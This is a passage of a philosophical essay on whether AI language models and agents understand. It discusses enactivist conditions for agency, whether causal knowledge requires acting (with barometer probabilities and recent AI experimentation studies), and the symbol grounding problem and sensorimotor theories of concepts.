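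These agents also literally change the terms of their interaction with the world. An agent that installs a missing program, or sets up a test that will report every later failure, changes what it can do and detect from then on, and it does so because of how its work is going. If the third condition required only modulation, there would be no reason to deny that such an agent meets it.

The full definition also requires the regulation to help keep the system itself going. The closest current agents come to this is condensing their own notes. A model can take in only so much text at once, so an agent that works for hours has to condense its notes before they exceed that limit, or the run breaks down. But the surrounding software often starts the condensing when the text reaches a length that engineers chose, and Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude regulation by a component that follows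 a fixed norm whatever the state of the whole system. An agent that worked out for itself when to condense its notes and what it had to keep would come closer to meeting the definition. Even then, the notes and weights would remain after a breakdown and anyone could restart the run, just as the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can recharge it.

### A robot with a learned controller

Barandiaran and Almendros say that models which handle images still lack an essential loop, in which a system's actions change what it senses, which in turn shapes its next action. This criticism is fair for a chat model looking at a photograph, but it doesn't apply to a robot whose learned model turns camera images into movements. If a cup starts to slip, the camera image changes, and the robot can adjust its grip.

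Better control does not make a robot more of an individual. Lifting things strengthens a person's muscles, within limits, but only wears out a robot's motors. Barandiaran and colleagues observed in 2009 that people usually call robots agents because their parts are bolted together into one moving thing and because their designers find what they do useful. Both are still true of robots with learned controllers, and neither makes a robot an individual in the required sense.

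Some researchers use less demanding conditions. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) uses three different ones, taken from Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann: embodiment, participation in language, and precariousness. It classifies "homeostatic" agents, which keep their internal conditions within limits, as embodied and precarious, but classifies personal AI agents with lasting memory as neither. It defines an artifact as precarious if it regulates the conditions of its own continued organization, integrity or capacity. A robot that keeps its battery charged might meet this definition just by regulating its capacity. It isn't precarious in Di Paolo and Thompson's sense, because its parts don't decay when the others stop maintaining them. Whether a machine counts as precarious therefore depends on which definition is used.

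### Which thing would be the agent

So far "the system" has meant whatever seemed natural in each case, but Barandiaran and Almendros point out that it is hard to say whether the system is the text being processed, the network that transforms it or the hardware underneath, which works the same way whatever the text is about. *Position* (2025), a paper on language model agents, describes an identity crisis and argues that such agents struggle to satisfy any set of criteria for agency.

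The weights are the most stable candidate but fit the definition worst. The definition requires a network of processes, and the weights are a stored file, in which no processes occur. Many computers can also use this file at once for unrelated conversations.

A single run of the model is a process with a beginning, an end and a record of its own. It is probably what most people mean when they say that "the agent" fixed a bug. But it depends on weights and hardware that don't depend on it, and one task may involve several runs that pass notes to one another. Whether those runs count as one agent or several seems to be a matter of convention, which is usually not the case for organisms.

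The third possibility is the character, meaning the recognizable manner, preferences and scruples that people encounter whenever they talk to a particular company's assistant. It outlasts any single conversation, and of these possibilities it is the closest to a web of habits. But it can change when someone asks the same model to play a pirate, so it is less firmly tied to the model's weights than a person's character is to her body.

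The company that runs a model, including its staff and servers, is a larger candidate for agency. A popular model earns money that pays for electricity and repairs, so its activity helps to keep it running. But this doesn't make the model self-sustaining, any more than good sales make a cookbook self-sustaining by getting it reprinted. The company or the publisher is the one that sustains itself. If the company is an agent, the model is part of that agent, but that doesn't settle whether the model understands.

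McGann (2014) asks in *Situated Agency* whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something people ascribe to them. If it is only ascribed, people could treat whichever candidate was most convenient as the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues would object that ascribing is itself something an agent does, so some agency must exist before any can be ascribed. That seems right about people, but it doesn't show that one part of an AI system is the real agent, and there may be no such part.

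### Goals that come from outside

If a language model can't be an agent because its goals came from outside it, then people don't seem to be agents either, since their liking for sugar came from evolution and their standards of proof came from teachers.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, locate norms in how a system sustains itself now, rather than in its evolutionary history, as most theories of this kind do. A person's taste for sugar is her own, however she acquired it, because it belongs to an organization that her eating helps to maintain. This is a good reply, but it also weakens the case against the model. If history doesn't determine whether a norm is one's own, the fact that training set the model's goals doesn't show that they aren't its own. The only remaining objection is that nothing in the model depends on meeting those goals.

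The individuality condition faces a similar difficulty. Reynolds and Baedke (2025), in *From autopoiesis to symbiotic entanglement*, argue that research on metabolism and on the microbes living in and on animals challenges ideas such as self-production and autonomy. Animals rely on other organisms for some of what keeps them alive, so a model can't fail the condition just because others maintain it. A defender of the condition has to argue that animals contribute to their own upkeep and models don't, which is a much better argument and largely true.

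The definition also applies to the child and the teacher, because Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a norm can begin in society, provided that the individual internalizes it, acts by it, and succeeds or fails. They add that the outcome may affect the individual, for instance her socially constructed identity. A girl who keeps getting proofs wrong may stop thinking of herself as good at mathematics, or may start checking her work. When an AI agent's proof fails, the agent records the failure in its notes, which changes what it tries next, but the model is unchanged after the run. This difference is real, but it has little to do with being alive, and engineers can reduce it by giving agents lasting records of their failures to guide later work.

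There is some reason to think that training itself gives the model habits. In constitutional AI, a method Barandiaran and Almendros describe, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and engineers then train it on the rewritten versions, so its past behavior changes how it tends to behave later. Within a conversation, a model that has adopted a certain tone is also likely to keep it.

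The comparison fails because a language model's dispositions don't fade with disuse. A path disappears if people stop walking on it, and the simulated robot's records fade unless it repeats the behavior. But a model's weights could sit on a disk for ten years, and its manner and competence would be the same. Its dispositions persist without any activity by the model, so they don't form a self-sustaining pattern in this sense. A system that kept learning from whatever it did, and lost what it stopped doing, would be a much stronger candidate. The definition allows such a system, and the simulated robot already learns and forgets in this way on a tiny scale.

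### Whether understanding needs agency

Even if the habits of the robot that circles the light amounted to agency, the robot still wouldn't understand anything about light. A bacterium meets all three conditions for agency and can't follow a story. Agency of this kind is therefore not enough for understanding, but the argument against AI requires a different claim, that it is necessary.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models are better understood as collective intelligence without agency, reversing the philosopher Luciano Floridi's description of such systems as agency without intelligence. In their view, most of that intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the training text, so this is hardly a concession that the models understand. On this account, though, failing the three conditions for agency doesn't settle whether a model has intelligence.

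A woman so completely paralyzed that she can't even move her eyes may still follow a play on the radio, although she isn't regulating any exchange with the world outside her. An enactivist can reply that her body is still maintaining itself, that she directs her own attention, and that she learned what words mean through years of acting in the world. But the body of someone in a deep coma also maintains itself, and that person follows nothing. The reply about attention is more promising, but an AI agent also selects what to examine next. The reply about learning may well be correct, yet it makes acting part of how she came to understand, and leaves open whether something other than acting could have produced the same understanding.

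Another approach ties understanding to being accountable for what one says. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) distinguishes communicative competence from epistemic agency, and draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that meaning something consists in taking part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. A pharmacist who says that two drugs are safe together has committed herself to explaining why if asked, and she may lose her license if she is wrong. A language model can explain and withdraw its advice, but it cannot lose a license. This is a serious reason not to let it run a pharmacy alone, but a weaker reason to deny that it understands the drugs, since a retired pharmacist on a desert island is accountable to nobody and still knows which drugs not to combine.

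Agency looks most relevant to understanding where it involves holding oneself to a standard, which means noticing that something has gone wrong and changing course because of it. AI agents have become much better at this. They still play no part in producing and maintaining themselves, but this condition has the least obvious connection to understanding a proof or a story about a burned hamburger.

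## Knowing by acting: causal understanding

Acting may also matter to understanding for the simpler reason that it shows people what their actions change, which they may not learn by only watching. Alva Noë and Evan Thompson, with the philosopher Mariel Goddu, have argued partly on this basis that language models know nothing. Part of their argument is about the limits of prediction. Simple arithmetic can make these limits exact, and researchers have begun to test them on people and AI systems.

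### What movement reveals

O'Regan and Noë argued in 2001 that perceiving depends on mastering sensorimotor contingencies, the links between movement and sensation. Rafiee and Sutton give examples from vision, hearing and touch. When people move their eyes to the left, everything in view shifts to the right. When they turn their heads, the timing and loudness of a sound change at each ear, which helps them tell where it comes from. When a finger moves across fine cloth, it picks up vibrations that depend on the finger's speed and direction.

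This mastery is a skill, like keeping a bicycle upright, and few people could state the rules. A dinner plate seen at an angle projects an oval onto the eye but looks round. On this account, it looks round because the viewer has a practical sense of how the oval would widen if she leaned over the plate. What she perceives therefore depends on what would happen if she acted. She doesn't have to lean over to see the plate as round, but she may have had to move at some point to acquire the skill.

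### The kitten carousel

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether animals have to move themselves to learn to see. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness, while the other sat in a basket connected by a linkage so that it moved whenever the first kitten did. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the first changed what it saw by walking.

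Held and Hein then tested ten pairs on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below one half and far below the other. They let each kitten step down from a central board twelve times. The active kittens always chose the shallow side, while the passive ones chose the two sides about equally often.

In 1970, Hein and his colleagues let kittens see with one eye while they walked and with the other while they were carried. The kittens later avoided the drop when using the first eye but not when using the second. So the passive kittens' failures didn't come from general timidity or reluctance to move.

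Other laboratories had difficulty repeating the carousel result. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues tested whether the passengers had simply paid less attention. They gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the shallow side from the deep one, though only the go-cart kittens had some control over where they went. Attention might also explain the result with one eye at a time, if kittens look harder while walking. Moving around probably helps kittens learn to see depth, but these experiments don't show that it is necessary.

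### The case against language models

In its first stage of training, a language model is more like the kitten in the basket, because it learns from a record of other people's exploring. In 2024, the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that such a model still has a kind of knowledge, which they called "instrumental knowledge" and defined by what the model can do. They contrasted it with people's "worldly knowledge", which they linked to structured inner models of how things work. They thought a language model might acquire some worldly knowledge too, depending on how useful it was for the model's tasks. For example, a system that only had to give directions for ten common journeys could memorize them, but one that had to route drivers around any closed road would do better with something like a map.

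Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything* (2024), rejected this proposal. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models are models, models are tools, and tools know nothing.
2. Being able to predict what comes next, from any number of observations, doesn't give anyone a grasp of what makes things happen.
3. That grasp comes from goal-directed action.
4. Language models only predict and don't act.
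5. Therefore language models don't understand causes and don't know anything.

They support the first premise by pointing out that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use these things, but a map or an abacus has no goals of its own, such as reaching a destination or paying a debt.

For the second, they imagine someone who sees colored lights on a wall repeat in the order green, yellow, red. She can predict that green will follow red, but she may not know that a traffic light outside the window is making the pattern, or what would change it. Rafiee and Sutton use the same example against the idea that a model could learn how the physical world works just by watching videos. They argue that such a model could continue the pattern but would have no other knowledge to use if the light broke or if someone needed to stop the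 traffic.

The third premise draws on research into how children learn about causes. Goddu and colleagues also object that Yildirim and Paul misuse the word "instrumental". Psychologists normally use it for what an animal learns about the results of its own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. A dog that expects food when a bell rings has learned to predict food, but not how to get it.

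The first premise alone would establish the conclusion. The other three form a separate argument for a narrower claim, that language models don't understand causes.

### Seeing and doing

The second premise depends on the difference between seeing something happen and making it happen. Suppose that storms come on 30 percent of days in a certain town. The needle of a barometer there falls on 90 percent of stormy days and on 10 percent of other days. Over 100 typical days, the record would look like this:

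| | Storm | No storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle falls | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Needle doesn't fall | 3 | 63 | 66 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The needle falls on 34 days, and a storm comes on 27 of them. The probability of a storm, given that someone sees the needle fall, is therefore:

P(storm | fall) = 27/34 ≈ 79%

Now suppose someone opens the case each morning and forces the needle down. This does nothing to the weather, so storms still come on 30 percent of days. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference by writing "do" for an action:

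P(storm | do(fall)) = 30%

The second figure doesn't follow from the table alone. In a strange town, falling needles might cause storms. The needle there falls at random on 34 percent of days, and storms follow 79 percent of its falls and about 5 percent of the other days. A year of records from this town would look like a year from the ordinary one, but forcing the needle down here would raise the chance of a storm to 79 percent. Forcing it down every morning for a few weeks would almost certainly show which town it was in, but no number of further records could.

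Anyone who knows how a barometer works can rule out the strange town without touching the needle, but that knowledge doesn't come from the table. Pearl argued on similar grounds that machine learning systems that only fit observed data can learn which things occur together, but not what would happen if someone intervened. Goddu and colleagues are therefore right about passive observation, at least without further assumptions about causes, but it is less clear that their point applies to text.

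### Learning from other people's experiments

Suppose the barometer's owner keeps a diary. Some entries say "the needle fell" and others say "I forced the needle down", and each then records whether a storm came. A system that learned to predict the rest of each entry would do best by giving a storm a 79 percent chance after the first phrase and 30 percent after the second. It would have learned the difference between seeing and doing in this case just by predicting text, because the owner had done the experiment and written down the results. So Goddu and her co-authors are wrong to treat learning by prediction as if it were always learning from passive observation.

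In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested how much a system can learn in this way. They trained a neural network to imitate records of an expert working with five linked quantities, A to E. The expert first changed each quantity to see what it affected, then used the results to make one of them, the target, as large as possible. In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. They then let the network act for itself in new cases where D strongly influenced E. It ran the experiments, discovered that D influenced E, and made nearly the best possible choices. These choices fit a full causal analysis better than shortcuts such as repeating whatever had raised the target most.

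They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Only two of these features ever mattered in the four written examples it was given, but it could often work out that the third mattered in the test. It could do this only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

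These results count against the third premise if it means that everyone has to learn about causes through their own actions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the data in a scientific paper don't become merely observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it. But they also found that watching a new case was not enough and the network had to intervene. They don't claim that passive learning works as well as active learning, and their networks of causes were small and simple.

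Goddu and her co-authors say that people's grasp of causes develops from experience of their own "and others' goal-directed actions". If watching other people's actions can help, they need to explain why reading about those actions can't. They could answer that a reader knows what "forced" means because she has pushed things herself. That may be true, but it concerns what gives words their meaning, not the limits of prediction.

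Another objection is that the model only repeats what knowledgeable people wrote. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as performing well above chance at identifying which of two things causes the other. The paper attributes this to patterns in scientific writing, which match real causes because the writers understood them. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that models did much worse on causal questions that arose after their training data ended. This suggests that at least some of their success came from memory, so a better test would use causes nobody has written about.

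### When the AI system runs the experiment

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, built a test of this kind around an invented machine that switched on when people put the right objects, called nexioms, on it. In one version any nexiom would start the machine, and in a harder version all the nexioms had to be on it together. The nexioms could be any of 16 possible sets of the four objects, and either rule might apply, so there were 32 possible explanations.

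The researchers recruited 306 adults. A third chose their own tests. Each person in another third watched one of these people's tests and results, much as the carried kitten received the sights that the walking kitten produced. In the harder version, 69 percent of those who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45 percent of those who watched. So acting helped, but almost half of the watchers learned a new cause without touching anything. Goddu and her co-authors could point out that the watchers already had a lifetime of acting behind them.

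The remaining third proposed tests of their own but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12 percent of them found the right objects in the harder version. The researchers conclude that it matters whether people see the outcomes of the tests they chose. But proposing one test and seeing the result of another could also be confusing, which would help explain why this group did so much worse than those who just watched.

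Six language models also ran their own tests. In the harder version, OpenAI's GPT-5 got both the objects and the rule right in 22 of 24 trials, compared with 34 of the 51 people who chose their own tests. In successful trials, it needed 10.4 tests on average, while people needed 11.2. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that the models still fell short of the top human participants. Because these six people were defined by their perfect scores, their average of only 8.5 tests is more informative than their accuracy. The other models did worse than GPT-5, and one succeeded only once in 24 trials. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken it.

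Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, separated prediction from causal understanding more directly. For each trial, their software generated a network of causes linking the properties of an imaginary crystal, such as its temperature and conductivity, to its resonant frequency. An AI agent received some earlier measurements and could experiment on one crystal. It then had to predict the frequency of another and state which properties influenced which. The researchers scored its causal claims from 0 to 1, where 1 meant it had found every link and added no false ones.

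Given six quantities and only past measurements, GPT-5.2 predicted the right frequency 92 percent of the time but scored 0.47 for its causal claims. When it could also choose its own experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80 percent, but its causal score rose to 0.80. These results strongly support Goddu and colleagues' second premise, because the agent predicted better when it had a worse grasp of the causes.

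The third premise also has some support. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues gave a smaller model the results of well-chosen interventions instead of letting it choose its own. On networks of four quantities, its predictions went from 48 to 90 percent correct, but its causal claims got worse. However, agents that experimented without any earlier measurements did poorly on both scores.

Many agents also stopped too soon, typically leaving about half of their experiments unused. Those that failed often settled on a theory that contradicted their own data. Making the smaller model check its theory against the data before answering raised its accuracy from 48 to 60 percent. People who neglected to check would seem careless, but we would not conclude that they didn't understand what a cause was.

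These results count most against the fourth premise, because language models chose and carried out the experiments. Goddu and her colleagues wrote that such models "do not really do anything at all". That reasonably described models that only continued text, but it doesn't fit the AI agents of 2026. An agent that suspects a line of code is causing a crash can delete the line and run the program again to see if it still crashes. Many models also now learn partly from their own attempts, which engineers reward according to the results, and not only from records of what other people did.

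An enactivist can answer that none of this is goal-directed action in the full sense, because the agent has no needs and its goals came from other people. But forcing down a barometer needle shows the same thing whether the person doing it longs for rain or is only following instructions. The test works as long as the decision to force the needle doesn't depend on the weather. In medical trials, researchers often assign a drug at random so that nobody's hopes or preferences can affect who gets it. Needs and desires may explain why children start to explore causes, but an experiment can be informative without them.

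### Whether a language model is only a tool

That leaves the first premise, that language models are tools and tools know nothing. If a tool is anything that people produce and use for their own purposes, then language models are tools, but some tools know things. People breed and train guide dogs for their own purposes, and a guide dog may well know the way home. If a tool is something people use that has no knowledge or aims of its own, then tools know nothing by definition, but whether language models are tools in that sense is what Yildirim and Paul dispute. As a separate argument, the premise therefore begs the question.

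The comparison with maps still has some force. A map shows where the roads are, but the traveler has to work out which one to take. An AI agent that has to get a parcel to Leeds can work out the route itself and change it if a road closes. The less the user has to know, the less plausible it is that all the knowledge belongs to the user. The makers may not have it either, since some AI systems have proved theorems nobody had proved before. Goddu and her co-authors could reply that telescopes also reveal things nobody knew, and no one thinks a telescope knows about the moons of Jupiter. But Galileo had to work out that the moving points of light were moons, whereas a system that produces a proof has done much of the corresponding work.

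They also call ChatGPT "a pretend subject", because its designers made it seem like someone who is really writing. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses debunking arguments against the idea that language models have minds, and their point could serve as one. If designers would have made the system seem knowledgeable whether or not it knew anything, its fluency is poor evidence of knowledge. But this argument removes only one reason for thinking the system has knowledge, and doesn't show that it has none. The argument is also much weaker against the crystal experiments, where an agent had to find the causal links and couldn't score well just by sounding as if it had.

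Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (2025), complain that people often dismiss language models as "just" predictors without saying which crucial ability they lack. The remark about maps is open to this complaint, but the argument about causes is not, because it names an ability and suggests how to test for it.

Yildirim and Paul can use their own definition to resist the first premise. If instrumental knowledge consists in being able to do certain things, it doesn't matter who built the system or whose purposes it serves. But by this definition, even a pocket calculator would have a little instrumental knowledge, because it can do sums. Instrumental knowledge would then be close to what most people call competence, and a system could have a great deal of it without understanding anything.

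## Whether word meaning needs the senses

When an AI agent finds out by experiment what changes a crystal's resonant frequency, it reports the result in words. Critics doubt that these words mean anything to the agent, because it has never felt warmth or held a crystal. This doubt goes back to an argument about dictionaries.

### The dictionary problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese, without knowing any other language, from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese characters, so the learner would never discover what any of them stood for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes it as the problem of how an AI system's symbols could have meaning in themselves, and not only for the people who interpret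 them.

All dictionaries are circular in this way. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of words and formally shows that nobody could learn all of it from its definitions alone. But a learner needs outside help with only some of the words. According to *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), about a tenth of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the others.

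Harnad thought that people learn their first words by sensing and handling things. A child who can already recognize horses and stripes can learn from a definition that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognize the first zebra she sees. A definition can connect a new word to the world only if some of the words in it are already connected to the world.

A language model learns from the way people use words, which gives it much more information than a dictionary would. Recipes, complaints and poems show that lemons go with fish, make people wince and roll off tables. But this information is still all in words, and in *Language Writ Large* (2024) Harnad compares such a model to a vast dictionary. He thinks the model has connected none of its words to the world, but can still teach people new words because they have already connected enough of the old ones.

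### Two claims about concepts

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed in 1999 that concepts reuse the brain systems for sensing and moving. On this view, thinking about football partly reactivates the brain activity involved in kicking a ball, seeing a pitch or hearing a shot. If concepts consist of traces of this activity, a system that has never sensed anything has nothing to make them from.

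People draw two conclusions about AI from ideas like these. The strong thesis is that words mean nothing to a system that has never sensed anything, which implies that a model trained only on text understands neither lemons nor logarithms. The weak thesis is that such a model lacks some features of some concepts, such as the taste of a lemon, so it might understand logarithms fully and lemons in part.

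### Moving while reading

In 2002, the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described movement toward the body, such as opening a drawer, and others described movement away from it, such as closing one. People answered by moving a hand toward or away from themselves, and were faster when their movement matched the direction described in the sentence. This action-sentence compatibility effect was for years a leading piece of evidence that people use their motor systems to understand language.

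In 2022, Richard Morey and colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak, published an attempt to repeat one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, using a plan registered in advance. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate of its size was essentially zero.

Some related results have held up better. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, describes experiments in which people read that someone hammered a nail into a wall or into a floor, then say whether a pictured object appeared in the sentence. They answer faster when the pictured nail points in the direction the sentence implies but doesn't state. Trott replicated the results of a 2006 study of implied shape and orientation. But he knows of no evidence that readers simulate smells, and most of this research uses sentences about concrete things like nails rather than abstract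 ones like justice.

These experiments suggest that people often imagine what they read about, but readers might be able to understand it without doing so. Trott compares this imagining to exhaust fumes, which an engine produces but doesn't need in order to run.

To find out whether understanding depends on the motor system, researchers have to interfere with that system. Trott reviews three ways of doing this:

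- In a 2003 study, patients with movement problems from damage to the right frontal lobe were less accurate at recognizing action verbs, while patients with damage to visual areas were less accurate with nouns for visible things.
- In a 2005 study, magnetic pulses to the arm area of the motor cortex led to faster responses to arm words than to leg words, and pulses to the leg area had the opposite effect.
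- In a 2013 study, tapping with the hands made people worse at remembering words for arm actions, and tapping with the feet mainly affected words for leg actions.

This is fairly good evidence that the motor system contributes something. But in the first two studies people only had to decide whether a string of letters was a word, and in the third they had to remember words for a short time. A person who is slow to recognize "kick" may still know what kicking is. The pulses also seem to have made some words easier to recognize, so they did not simply interfere.

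### What blind people know about appearance

People blind from birth provide a more direct test, since they learn words for things they have never seen. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what 20 such adults knew about the appearance of animals with the knowledge of two sighted groups, of 20 and 35 adults. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and color. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about everything except color.

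The pattern of disagreements between blind and sighted participants suggested that blind participants worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. The two groups did not agree most about color, as they should have if blind people learned about appearance by remembering what sighted people told them, since color was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words.

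In 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but understood just as well how color works. Both groups thought that two bananas were more likely to share a color than two cars were, because bananas get their color from being bananas. They said the same of two stop signs, whose color serves a purpose. Both groups also reasoned alike about objects the researchers had invented.

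So people can understand something about color without ever having seen it. This counts against theories that require each word to connect directly to its own sense, such as sight for color words, but not against Harnad's. He could say that blind people understand "yellow" as the child understands "zebra", through other words that they have connected to touch, hearing and movement. A model trained only on text has no words connected to the senses or to movement.

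### Comparing people's ratings with models'

Researchers can use language models to test how much text alone can teach. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of more than 4,400 English words with ratings thousands of people had given in two earlier surveys. Seven of the rated features were general, such as how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hands or torso. Because a model kept answering that it had no body, the researchers asked how much human beings experience each thing.

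People don't agree perfectly with one another, so the researchers used the agreement between individuals as their benchmark. The table shows the number of features on which they found no good evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

| Model | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
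| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers also compared which words each model treated as similar, as people treat "pasta" and "noodles". The models again did best on the general features. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse on movement than on the senses, while Google's PaLM and Gemini did about equally badly on both.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. Concepts of movement may depend more on having a body, or people may write less about how they move. Nobody needs to write down what the torso does when someone gets out of a chair. The first would support the embodied view, but the second would show only that the training text left out information about movement.

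The researchers also tested whether training on images narrows the gap. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from both images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. The more closely people's ratings linked a feature to vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. The link to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The improvement extended to touch, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough.

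But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, which OpenAI did not disclose. In the comparison with individual people, its largest gain was on taste, which was barely related to vision in people's ratings. Training on images can't easily explain that gain, so better learning from text may account for some of the others too. Gemini, which had also trained on images, still fell well short of the human benchmark on vision.

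All four models date from 2023, and newer studies have not settled the matter. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) considers further training as a remedy for the same shortfall. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* adapts the nail experiment and similar ones for models that process both images and text. These models were sensitive to the color and shape a sentence implied, but not to the size or orientation.

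*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that language models also anchor abstract concepts differently from people. If models differed from people only because they couldn't see or touch, they should differ least on abstract concepts. Some embodied theorists would say that people understand a word like "justice" partly through emotions and bodily feelings, which models also lack. The difference may also have causes unrelated to bodies.

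Even a perfect match would not show whether a model knows what an experience is like, because the ratings test what it knows about people's experience. A woman born without a sense of smell could correctly rate coffee as something people experience strongly through smell and still not know what it smells like.

### A thinker without senses

The evidence so far bears mostly on the weak thesis. To test the strong thesis on people, researchers would need someone who had never had any senses, including a sense of her own body. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) knows of no such person and thinks it very likely that one would never learn to think. But this would be a fact about human development, and he is asking whether any possible being could think without ever having sensed anything.

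Chalmers starts from the medieval philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created floating in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he existed. This man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers imagines a being that never had any and can't even form mental images. At first it thinks only about arithmetic, from simple sums to a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

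Chalmers argues that if people can conceive of such a being, it is possible unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise. There would be such a reason if all concepts consisted partly of sensory traces, or if all thinking involved the body. He thinks the evidence supports these claims for only some concepts and some thinking. He adds that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory basis.

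The imagined thinker could also have ideas such as cause, truth and existence, and could speculate that something outside it was causing its thoughts. It couldn't fully grasp redness, loudness, pain or dancing, and it could think about a particular person, such as Barack Obama, only as whoever fits some description. If it could exchange written messages, it could learn about Obama much as people learn about strangers from newspapers, but its grasp of redness would still be secondhand. Chalmers therefore rejects the strong thesis but accepts something close to the weak one.

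One objection is that people can conceive of impossible things. Before anyone knew the chemistry of water, people could have imagined it without hydrogen. Thinking might likewise have a hidden nature that involves the senses. Chalmers accepts this possibility but sees no convincing candidate for such a nature. He also argues that a being without senses that did everything else thinking involves would be on a par with a thinker, whatever we called it. This seems a good reply to someone who merely points out that human thought happens to use the senses. An enactivist, though, claims that the hidden nature is sense-making by a living body, so her disagreement with Chalmers depends on the earlier arguments about life, not on what people can imagine.

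Chalmers also supposes that his thinker is conscious, and he doesn't claim to have shown that language models think. He concludes only that their lack of senses is not, by itself, a reason to deny that they think.

### Connecting words to the world through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensory experience doesn't solve Harnad's problem either. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do, and a neural network that learns to predict how the recordings continue. The network would link the word "dog" to the look of dogs, the sound of barking and the movements of stroking fur. But it would still be linking recordings to each other, which doesn't explain how any of them came to be about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a state inside the system has to meet two conditions to be about something.

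First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Language models can meet this condition through the people who wrote their training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because other people's words connect them to it. Training connects a model to things in the same way.

The second condition is that learning or selection has given the state a function, so that it can fail to perform it. Smoke carries information, but it can't be wrong because it has no such function. Predicting the next word isn't the right function, because success is measured against another word rather than the world. But the later training on people's ratings partly rewards truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so that a false statement about uranium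 misrepresents the world.

On this account, adding a body may make no difference. In the SayCan project, a language model connected to a robot broke a request for an apple into steps such as finding the apple and picking it up. But nobody adjusted the model based on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's contact with apples gave the model's words no new connection to apples.

The weak point is the raters, who can reward only what they believe. If they all think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, they will reward the model for agreeing. The model's function might then be to say what raters accept rather than what is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that parents also correct children according to their own beliefs, and that a system can have a function and perform it badly. Newer training methods offer a better answer. When engineers reward a model for writing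 a program that passes its tests, success depends on what the program does, regardless of what anyone believes. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only a direct link between representations and things in the world could solve the problem, but thinks it remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that, even if they are right, a model may not understand what its internal states are about. Some cells in the brain's visual areas represent edges without understanding anything about edges. A model's internal states could likewise be about uranium without the model understanding anything about it.

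### Starting from the conversation

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think it is a mistake to start from a theory of grounding. Nobody needed a theory of reference to accept that people can talk about Paris. They think people can observe just as directly that ChatGPT, asked for the capital of France, says something about Paris. They conclude that any theory of grounding that implies otherwise is wrong.

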